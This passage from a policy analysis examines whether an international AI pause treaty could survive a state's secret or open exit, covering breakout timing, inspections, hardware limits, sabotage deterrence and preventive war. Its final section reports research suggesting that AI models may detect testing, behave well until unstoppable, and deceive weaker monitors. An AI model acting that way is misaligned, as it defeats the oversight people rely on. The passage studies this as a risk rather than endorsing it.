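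If the state that left the treaty was already ahead, it does not need to catch up with anyone. The window for other states to restart their programmes then closes when its lead in capability becomes too large for them to counter, which is much harder to date.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tries to work out how long the window would be and whether it would last. In the model, two countries agree to pause AI development when one of them is six months behind. The follower then breaks the pause in secret while the leader keeps to it. The follower's progress comes from two sources:

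follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term is diffusion, which here covers everything the follower learns from the leader's work. Each month it closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap.

A simplified version, in which the follower's own research never speeds up, shows why catching up takes longer than six months. It starts with a gap of 100 points. Each month, diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap, and the follower gains another 3.4 points from its own research.

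| Months after breakout | Gap remaining | Follower's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower slows down as it catches up because there is less left to copy. At its initial speed, it would cover the whole gap in six months, but the last third of the gap takes as long as the first two-thirds. In the full model, where the follower's own research does speed up, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap a month and initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

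The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan takes both it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then works backwards to the amount of copying they imply. A follower that had kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months. The length of the window therefore depends on a rate of diffusion that nobody has measured directly.

### The window shrinks during a pause

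Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the gap between their models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, whereas sales of AI chips have recently doubled every nine. A follower that breaks out later has more chips, so it closes the same gap in less time. After 24 months, its catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74.

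The paper then asks how long both countries would go on paying for inspections. It gives each possible outcome a score:

- 3.2 for a country whose breakout goes unanswered
- 2.5 for each country if both keep to the pause, before the cost of inspections
- 1.0 for each country if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival advances.

If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts and the cheating country gets only 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, it can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspectors therefore need a 32 per cent chance of finding a breakout before the other country catches up. If the catch-up time halves, they have half as long, so inspections have to be twice as intensive.

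The countries will pay only a limited amount for inspections. Each gains 1.5 more from the pause than from racing, which at the paper's assumed price buys at most 0.056 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. At this rate, inspectors need 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, to reach a 32 per cent chance of success.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Worth paying for? |
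|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, this would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

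### What moves the date

The date is quite sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the model | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never start |
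| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can never start |

When monitoring is cheap, the agreement holds until month 31.8. It breaks down then only because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a follower to catch up.

Safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In the paper's simulation, bringing the follower's safety research up to the leader's level cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. This raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is a little less tempting and both countries will pay a little more for inspections.

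A follower that had as many chips as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would depend little on copying. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, but the agreement could still start if monitoring cost half as much.

The follower in the main example is very weak. Its own research goes only as fast as it could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. One Institute for Progress estimate gives American developers about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which would put China at about 6 per cent. In the closest case Gan works out, equivalent to about 7 per cent, the follower catches up in 9.1 months and the agreement lasts until month 8.

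Anything that slows the follower's copying or research gives the leader more time to respond. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead raises it to 13.5 months.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. The scores depend on the values placed on survival and on strategic control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The model also leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and the possibility that a pause would discourage companies from buying chips. If chip stocks stopped growing, the clock would stop too. A treaty could try to stop that growth, but it would have to limit chip production as well as training.

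Lengthening the whole takeoff from 18 months to 36 moves the last date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Both versions assume the same 12-month catch-up time, so this doesn't show that takeoff speed is unimportant in general.

The model's most serious limitation is that it counts the leader as having lost its position once the follower overtakes it. Yet in the paper's own simulation, a leader that does nothing for the full 36 months still wins the race to the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower passes the leader after a year, but it then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Meanwhile, the leader's computing power grows 64-fold. When the leader restarts, it makes progress in under four months that would originally have taken 18, and it finishes at month 39.6.

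If "decisive" means finishing first, the follower's breakout fails. Otherwise, it succeeds only if the follower can do something lasting during its lead of about two years. The paper assumes that it can but does not model how.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. With the scores above it is, because restarting is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting only 0.6. But if a race had an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, as in the paper's main takeoff scenario, the leader would at first prefer to let the follower go ahead. It would take about six months of safety research to make a race safe enough for the threat to be believable. Under these assumptions, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

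### From secret cheating to open exit

If a state leaves the treaty openly, the others know on the first day, so their response doesn't depend on how good the inspectors are. They still have to decide to restart their programmes and then do so. If that takes three months, the leader has nine months to spare when a follower leaves at the start of the pause, but less than three months when the follower leaves after two years.

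In the paper's scoring, a state that leaves openly gets 1.0 if its rivals respond in time. If it stays, it gets 2.5 minus a deduction for inspections, which leaves 1.64 at the start of the pause and 1.04 at month 18. Leaving openly is therefore better only if the state expects its rivals to respond too late or not at all. This calculation assumes that a timely restart puts a rival back exactly where it was, but a government that restarted after five months might recover only part of the progress it had lost.

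A state could also combine the two approaches by training in secret for four months and announcing its departure only afterwards. Other states would then have four months less to restart their programmes than they thought.

The model is much less informative about an exit by the leader, because Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond. An alternative version treats the leader's breakout as decisive once it has made as much progress as in the first 12 months of an unrestricted takeoff. The leader makes that progress faster with more chips, so it would need only 7.0 months if it left after a one-year pause and 3.9 months if it left after two years. In the two-year case, a follower that needed four months to restart its programme would be too late.

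### A five-year pause between near equals

Gan offers these conditions as a test for a specific proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and delay it until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not expect governments to adopt it. The consequences it describes are predictions of what would happen if they did.

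Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This openness is meant to let governments see what everyone is doing and enforce the limits. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a play on nuclear mutually assured destruction in which computing power is at risk instead of cities. The AI Futures Project wants several companies in several countries to advance slowly together because it thinks a secret race would end either with humans losing control or with a tiny group holding the only superintelligent AI for some months.

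According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the 2029 agreement pauses new models but lets people keep using existing ones. By 2030, most countries have joined a consortium that manages development. AI then advances in stages to the level of top human experts by 2035 and stays there until 2040, while researchers work out how to make more advanced systems safe. During the pause, each side declares its chips, inspectors count them, and training takes place only in audited data centres.

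Five years is more than three times as long as Gan's main example lasts. The plan also deliberately makes countries more alike, which shortens the time they have to respond. It would spread computing power to other countries, and ITmedia reports that it envisages economic growth of about 100 per cent a year by 2035. An economy growing that fast could presumably add chips very quickly, which would further shorten the time countries have to respond.

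The comparison is rough, though, because the two pauses start at very different levels of AI capability. The modelled pause begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, while Plan A's begins near the top of the model's scale, where research runs ten times as fast for the same computing power. Starting at that higher level should leave other states even less time to respond. But if all research were public, a state that broke out would start with no secret methods, and every other country could restart from the same point.

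*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an online essay about the plan, says the deal breaking down is a bigger and more neglected risk than secret projects. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* doubts that the deal would happen, and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

### Four months' notice or twelve

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a 12-month notice period for withdrawal, while Finke recommends four months for an almost opposite purpose.

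Finke considers a country that never signed the agreement, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the legal limit, and is beginning to build a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free of the limits by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the notice period for leaving should be no longer than that. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

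The 12-month period protects the states that stay by giving them time to discuss the exit, try to reverse it and prepare their own response. Four months might be enough if they still have their chips and engineers, but probably not if they have scrapped their data centres and would have to rebuild them first.

A notice period also lets a second state limit the first state's head start by giving notice soon after it. If the second state gives notice a week later, it becomes free to train a week later. As long as both wait for their notice to expire, the head start is one week, whether the treaty requires four months' notice or 12. A longer period mainly gives slow governments more time to decide. It also gives the departing state longer to prepare, and more reason to start early in secret.

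### Limits built into the chips

How quickly other states can restart also depends on how the treaty enforces its limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two ways of using a small security processor added to AI chips. The processor could report what the chip has been doing, so that other countries can check compliance, or it could enforce the rules itself by blocking prohibited training runs.

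If the chips only report how they are used, any country can break the rules whenever it likes, but the others can stop complying as soon as they find out, because their chips will run anything too. Aarne and Petrie think this makes leaving first less valuable, and that such an agreement would probably be more stable than one whose chips block prohibited uses.

If the chips enforce the treaty's limits, a government that leaves must defeat the security processor or make new chips without one before it can start training. Making new chips, at least, would take long enough for others to react. But a government that has secretly found a way round the limits can start at once, while the countries that relied on them have to work out how to unlock their own chips.

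The departing state might even be able to keep the other states' chips locked. In one design, every major power must approve a change to the rules, and each version of the rules expires after a few months. A state that had freed its own chips could refuse to approve anything, and the others' chips would shut down when their current rules expired. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules, which would keep the chips running but under the old limits.

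In Gan's model, a two-month delay in restarting means the agreement ends in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If unlocking the chips took that long, their built-in limits would prevent a hasty exit but make a well-prepared one considerably more tempting.

Aarne and Petrie also calculate when leaving first would be worthwhile. They give the existing balance of power a value of 1, winning the race a value of 1.5, and losing or catastrophe a value of 0. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state should leave only if going first gives it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning:

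1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

They expect rapid detection to keep the chance of winning close to 50 per cent. But if winning were worth 2, a 56 per cent chance would be enough, which even a small head start might provide. They concede that built-in limits would be better if a state could win within hours of breaking the rules, but in 2025 they did not find such a quick win very plausible.

### Why one exit can lead to others

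A state that obeys a limits agreement gives up progress in return for other states doing the same, and it no longer gets much in return once a major rival leaves. If it then restarts its own programme, the remaining states have less reason to comply. If China left and the United States responded, for example, Britain, France and India would be keeping limits that neither of the leading powers observed. If the treaty relied on inspections alone, they would all have large numbers of unrestricted chips, which is why Aarne and Petrie warn that such an agreement could unravel very suddenly.

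The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, which under the treaty's terms ended the limits for every party. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. The United States began one that October, and Japan began the *Yamato* in November. The first of the British ships entered service in late 1940, the American one in April 1941, and the *Yamato* in December 1941.

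Japan gained no head start by leaving the treaty, because its rivals had two years to prepare, but it did gain a much larger ship. Britain, France and the United States had agreed in 1936 to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons unless a country outside the agreement built bigger ones. They used that exception in 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building. By then Japan was already building the *Yamato*, at more than 60,000 tons. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, letting the remaining members raise the cap together if a state left. But like Japan's rivals, they would not know how far that state had got.

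More recently, five countries left the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland announced its own plans two weeks later. By the end of August, all five had given formal notice, which takes effect after six months.

These withdrawals are weak evidence of a cascade. All five countries were responding to Russia, which had never joined the convention and was using mines in Ukraine. They would have had much the same reason to leave even if none of their neighbours had left, although acting together probably made it easier politically. Nearly all of the more than 160 countries in the convention stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

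A treaty limiting AI would probably work more like the naval treaties than the landmine ban. Finnish mines don't threaten Portugal, so Portugal has no reason to buy its own. But a sprint towards superintelligence could threaten everyone, and only a few states have enough chips to sprint in response. If those few all left, the treaty would collapse, but the first state to leave would no longer be sprinting alone.

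### Does a counter-sprint cancel the head start?

Restarting stops a state's lag from growing but doesn't remove it. The table applies Gan's growth equation to two states that have equally good AI and the same number of chips when the first one leaves the treaty. The first state takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering (0 per cent) to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field (100 per cent). The second state starts after a delay and copies nothing from the first.

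| Delay before the second state restarts | Its level when the first state finishes | Time until it finishes too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 0.4 months |
| 3 months | 71% | 1.1 months |
| 6 months | 52% | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 23% | 5.2 months |

The lag in months shrinks because the second state does more of its research later, when both states have more chips. If chip stocks stayed the same, a three-month delay would still be a three-month lag at the end. Although the lag shrinks, the gap in ability is widest around when the first state finishes. After a three-month delay, the second state is only 71 per cent of the way to the finish at that point, although it gets there about a month later.

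A month is far too short to build interceptors, warships or an economy that outgrows everyone else's. It might be long enough for a cyberattack, including one that stops the second state from finishing its own programme. Restarting promptly therefore rules out most of the ways a lead could become decisive, but not the fastest ones. It also sets two states racing, which adds to the risk that one of them loses control of its AI.

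Computing power could matter more than a delay in restarting. In this model, four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research. A group of states with four times the leaver's computing power could restart three months late and still finish five months before it. If the leaver instead had four times the group's computing power, the group would finish more than nine months after it. States would gain a lot by pooling their chips, but they would have to trust one another with the result just after a treaty between them had failed.

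A state that was well ahead when its rival left may not need a full sprint. Gan calculates that a leader could stay ahead of the weak follower in the main example by devoting less than 1 per cent of its computing power to research to improve its AI, compared with 50 per cent in a full sprint. At less than 1 per cent, the follower would eventually come so close that the leader had no time to react to anything unexpected. If the leader used 5 per cent, the follower would always be at least four and a half months from catching up. The leader could then respond quickly to an exit and put far more of its computing power into safety than it could in a full sprint. It would have to go faster against a rival with more chips or better methods of its own.

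## Could other states stop the sprint by threats, sabotage or force?

If the other states restarted their own programmes, they would still be some months behind the state that had left the treaty. They could also try to slow that state down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would try to slow any rival that sought to dominate through AI, with or without a treaty. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

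### How the threat is supposed to work

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival could keep control of the AI and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think either prospect would lead other powers to disrupt the project. They describe responses that escalate from spying and covert sabotage of training to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to stop.

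On this argument, the threat alone should deter because the projects are so exposed. A government that expects to lose its project before it succeeds has little reason to start. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that frontier data centres cost billions and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and fixing it would take time and money away from research.

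Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop the project beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who the saboteur is.

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND object that sabotage leaves a state about as badly off as giving in, because it loses its programme either way. Suppose a government thinks it has a one in five chance of finishing before anyone stops it. If it gives up, it has no chance, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, because the state has to devote resources to protection and may choose less alarming methods.

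A treaty would weaken the RAND objection. A state that complied could keep running older models for its hospitals and banks. If it later left the treaty to sprint, an attack on its data centres could stop those services as well as the sprint.

### Would anyone see it in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could track a rival's progress well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but satellite images don't show better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, apparently surprised senior American officials. Arnold also warns that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so monitoring could raise tensions.

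Nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous an AI model is, whereas nuclear inspectors can often settle a question with a physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions.

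Even good analysts would raise many false alarms if secret sprints were rare. Suppose they examine 100 suspicious data centres, five of which house a banned project. If they detect nine in ten of the real projects and wrongly flag one in ten of the other sites, they will flag four or five sites correctly and nine or ten wrongly. If a government attacked every site they flagged, about two-thirds of its targets would contain no banned project.

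Governments would also have to agree on what counts as too far. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts say months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if necessary. But without inspectors on site, other states would struggle to tell whether people or AI systems were doing the research.

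In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning from his earlier RAND paper with Rehman that such uncertainty could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least add talks, inspections and a known order of escalation.

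### How much delay sabotage could buy

If the other states are also restarting their own programmes, sabotage only has to delay the sprint long enough for them to catch up. A rival that starts three months late, with equally good AI and as many chips, needs to delay the leaver by only three months.

Suppose the sprint needs six months of research, and the attack comes after two. The table assumes that research speed is proportional to the number of working chips and that the state can't replace lost chips.

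| Damage | Time to finish after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A spoiled training run, which engineers restart from a week-old copy | 4 months and 1 week | 1 week |
| Half the chips destroyed | 8 months | 4 months |
| Nine-tenths of the chips destroyed | 40 months | 3 years |

Covert sabotage would cause longer delays if engineers took months to notice it. The Stuxnet computer worm apparently broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010 before Iran understood what was happening. But Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Bombing can also fail to end a programme. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb.

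Destroying half of a great power's chips would be a very large operation. Mazarr thinks an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets, which neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. The data centre at Horinger has less than 3 per cent of the roughly 3 million H100 equivalents that China may have by the end of 2026. China would need about 37 sites of that size to hold all its chips, and if the sites were smaller, there could easily be hundreds.

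Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could hide its computing underground or spread it over many places. Spreading it out would slow training. If the state in the opening example split its 100,000 chips among 20 sites, one site alone would need more than 15 months for a training run that all 20 together could finish in a little over three weeks. Fast connections between the sites would recover some of that speed. Dispersal would protect the later part of a sprint better than the beginning, because once the state had a model that could do AI research, each site could run its own copies with much less need to communicate.

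### Threatening a nuclear power

The victim of sabotage can threaten to hit back, which Wildeford and Delaney consider MAIM's biggest problem. The 2018 American nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance, which may never come, to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American threats as evidence that a vague red line can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if such threats protect the grid, they could also protect the data centres used for a sprint.

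Threats to take the lower steps of the ladder are easier to believe. States often break into one another's networks without going to war. In 2024, American agencies reported that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had gained lasting access to networks that run American infrastructure. The leaver would also struggle to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over a few sabotaged training runs.

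Physical strikes could cause much longer delays, but they are the hardest threat to believe. Other countries have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would be far riskier.

### What an open exit changes

If a state left the treaty openly, other governments would no longer have to guess from its power use whether it had abandoned the limits. If inspectors had worked in its data centres until that week, those governments would also know where most of its chips were, at least until it moved them. While the treaty was still in force, they could prepare to use both pieces of information.

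An open exit would also affect what other governments considered legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people now see training a large model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Parties to a treaty would already have condemned training above the cap, and they could authorise a response in advance, as the draft treaty's protective-action clause does. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to help produce enforceable agreements, because states will accept strict limits only if they can detect and stop violations.

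But the exit itself would make a poor red line. If the treaty allows withdrawal, attacking a state on the day it gives notice would punish it for using a legal right. The parties could choose a later event, such as the state refusing to give up its large clusters or starting a training run above the cap. They would then have a clear signal to act on, but each might hope that another would carry out the attack and face the retaliation.

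### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A *preventive war* is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Misunderstanding can cause such a war, but a shift in power can also cause one when both sides know all the facts. Patell and Guest cite 2006 work by the political scientist Robert Powell as a classic account of how this happens.

In a simple example of this logic, two equally strong states share everything of value, worth 100 in total. Of this, 5 comes in the next six months and 95 afterwards. One state has left the treaty, and the other must decide whether to attack.

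- If it attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything, and the war costs it 20. It can expect 50 − 20 = 30.
- If it waits and the leaver becomes dominant, its chance of winning a later war falls to 5 per cent. The leaver might give it the whole 5 now, but would later have little reason to let it keep more than 5 per cent of the other 95. It can expect about 10.

War would leave each state with an expected 30, so both would be better off if the leaver kept 60 and gave the other state 40. But once the leaver was dominant, nothing would force it to keep a promise to give the other state 40, so the other state would attack.

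The waiting state's decision depends heavily on the size of the shift, and also on its losses from war. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, it could expect 43 from waiting and would have no reason to attack. If its losses from war were 45, attacking would be worth only 5, so it would wait even if it was certain to be dominated. Nuclear weapons can deter a preventive war by making the losses this large.

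Uncertainty about whether the sprint will succeed also favours waiting. If a failed sprint would leave the state with its usual 50, then at the original cost of war the state should attack only if it thinks the leaver has at least about a 50 per cent chance of dominance.

### How likely is such a war?

Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, as the most convinced that it is likely, and a 2025 work by Burdette and co-authors at the other. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

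Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country complete superiority. He cites reports that Chinese experts see AI as a long competition in which using it widely matters as much as having the best model. But he accepts that one clear threshold could change how governments think.

History gives some support to the view that war is unlikely. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons, and in the early 1960s they considered striking China's nuclear programme before its first test. In 1969, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's small arsenal. In all three cases, leaders expected a rival to grow more dangerous but decided not to attack.

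Those leaders could reasonably expect their own weapons to keep deterring the rival. A government that thought a sprint would soon make its nuclear forces useless would have less reason to wait. A sudden treaty exit could also give it a clear threshold for acting, which ordinary AI progress lacks. War would probably still be unlikely, because it would do enormous damage and the benefits of stopping the sprint would be uncertain, but it would be more likely than in today's AI race.

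### Promising not to use the lead

Patell and Guest suggest that a leading state could lower the risk of attack by showing that it would not use AI to destroy its rivals, even if it could. They write about the United States, but a state that had left a treaty would also have to give its rivals a reason to believe this.

One answer is *costly signalling*, which means backing a promise with a sacrifice that a less sincere government would be unwilling to make. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal.

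| Kind of cost | Example | Would it stop an aggressive state from pretending? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if the state breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Only if the damage outweighs the gains from dominance |
| Paid at the start, whatever happens | Money spent to show good faith | No, because it would gladly pay to avoid an attack |
| Paid over time, whatever happens | A continuing expense | No, for the same reason |
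| Paid at the start and recovered by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party | Only if the deposit is large enough |

A very large prize weakens all of these deterrents. If a government thought dominance was worth $50 trillion, it would willingly forfeit a $5 trillion deposit, even though that is about a sixth of America's yearly output. It might also use its new power to take the deposit back. Its reputation would matter less once it no longer needed other countries' goodwill.

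Intentions can change too. A president who sincerely promised restraint could leave office, or become less restrained as dominance came within reach. A state that had just abandoned a treaty would find it even harder to convince others, because a record of keeping promises helps make new ones believable.

A *foreclosure guarantee* would make the feared action impossible, so rivals wouldn't have to judge the state's intentions. For example, a state could build AI that refuses to design weapons for a first strike, whoever asks. But developers can't yet train models to refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo that training. Rivals would also have to be sure that the state had no secret model without the restriction. Even a restricted model might make scientific discoveries that helped the state build such weapons, or help develop an unrestricted successor.

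Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust another state not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that a rival may not need complete trust if it has enough doubt that disaster would follow. Suppose the rival sees a 90 per cent chance that dominance is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the leading state would then achieve it, and an 80 per cent chance that the leading state would use it to destroy others. Multiplying these gives a 58 per cent chance of disaster, enough for the rival to attack in the example above. If reassurance lowered the last figure to 60 per cent, the total would fall to 43 per cent and the rival would wait.

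Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to disperse and protect its data centres, keep up with its rivals and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it. This approach conflicts with MAIM, under which states would leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Well-protected data centres would make a surprise attack less tempting while every state kept to the treaty, but would also make a sprint harder to stop after one state left.

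### Before and after someone copies the model

The table gives rough judgements of how soon each response could have an effect and what it could still achieve after the leaver had trained a powerful model and stored copies elsewhere.

| Response | Earliest effect | After the leaver has copied the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage using access gained before exit | Days to weeks | Can slow further research but is unlikely to find every copy |
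| Cyber sabotage prepared after exit | Probably months | The same |
| Strikes on known data centres | Days to weeks after a decision | Can reduce the number of copies running |
| An embargo on new chips | Months to years | Can limit later growth |
| Public promises by the leaver | Days | Weak, since it may no longer need others' goodwill |
| Holding the leaver's chips abroad as a deposit | At once if they are already there, otherwise months | Works only while the leaver still needs those chips |
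| Guarantees built into models or chips | Probably years | Fail if the leaver keeps an unrestricted copy |

Only sabotage, strikes and promises could have much effect within weeks, unless the treaty had already placed chips in other countries. Sabotage would require governments to have gained access to one another's networks while the treaty still held. If they discovered these preparations, the treaty might collapse sooner.

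Destroying the data centre that trained a model doesn't destroy copies stored elsewhere. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so it would fit in the combined memory of the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. Destroying the large data centres would still slow the sprint, because a cluster that small could not do the work of thousands of AI researchers. But the cluster could run a few copies to look for flaws in other countries' software, and an attacker would be very unlikely to find every such cluster. Governments planning to use force would therefore have a strong reason to act before the model was finished, when they would know least about whether the sprint would succeed.

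## Would the danger of losing control keep a state from leaving?

A sprint could also endanger the state that runs it, through *loss of control*. This means failing to keep an advanced AI system acting within its instructions, with severe consequences. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the governments most attracted to a sprint should also be the most worried about this danger.

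### The trap

The title refers to proposals for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that they think supporters of such a race have to make:

- The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
- Governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but describes what would follow if both were true. An AI system that could overwhelm any great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's existence.

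They argue that racing for a decisive lead would also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved slowly, rivals could copy it or intervene before the lead became decisive, so a decisive lead probably requires very fast progress. But fast progress leaves developers little time to work out how to control each new system, and methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one. A government that believes racing could give it a decisive lead therefore has good reason to fear losing control of its AI.

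The argument that losing control would be severe is more convincing than the argument that it is likely. Katzke and Futerman say that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they end by calling its probability high. Their reasoning supports only the claim that fast progress makes it more likely. If the risk rose from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, many governments would probably accept it.

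A state might also hope to win with narrower AI, such as a system that only tracks submarines. Losing control of that system would be much less dangerous. But disarming a nuclear rival would take success in several fields at once, and a state that wanted to do this within months would probably need AI that could do most kinds of research and planning.

Katzke and Futerman add that even perfectly obedient AI could be dangerous, because the few people who command it could use it against their own country, for example in a coup. This risk is a weaker deterrent, since the people deciding whether to sprint may expect to be in command.

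### Would a decisive AI stay under control?

Developers train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they largely can't tell why a model behaves well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Current models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes act differently as a result. A model with goals of its own would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Its developers can't safely test what it would do then, which is what they would most want to know.

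A government could keep its AI in a guarded data centre and have people check everything it does. That would be safer but would give up much of the military benefit. Suppose the AI takes a million actions a day while attacking foreign networks, and a person needs one minute to check each action. Checking them all would require more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Weaker AI models could check the actions faster, but a stronger model might be able to deceive them.

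Control may still be possible. Developers could make AI more capable in small steps and use each generation they trust to help check the next. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's existence or that it is no threat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of permanently losing human control. These are opinions about systems that nobody has built, so they are weak evidence for any particular probability.

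### What haste adds

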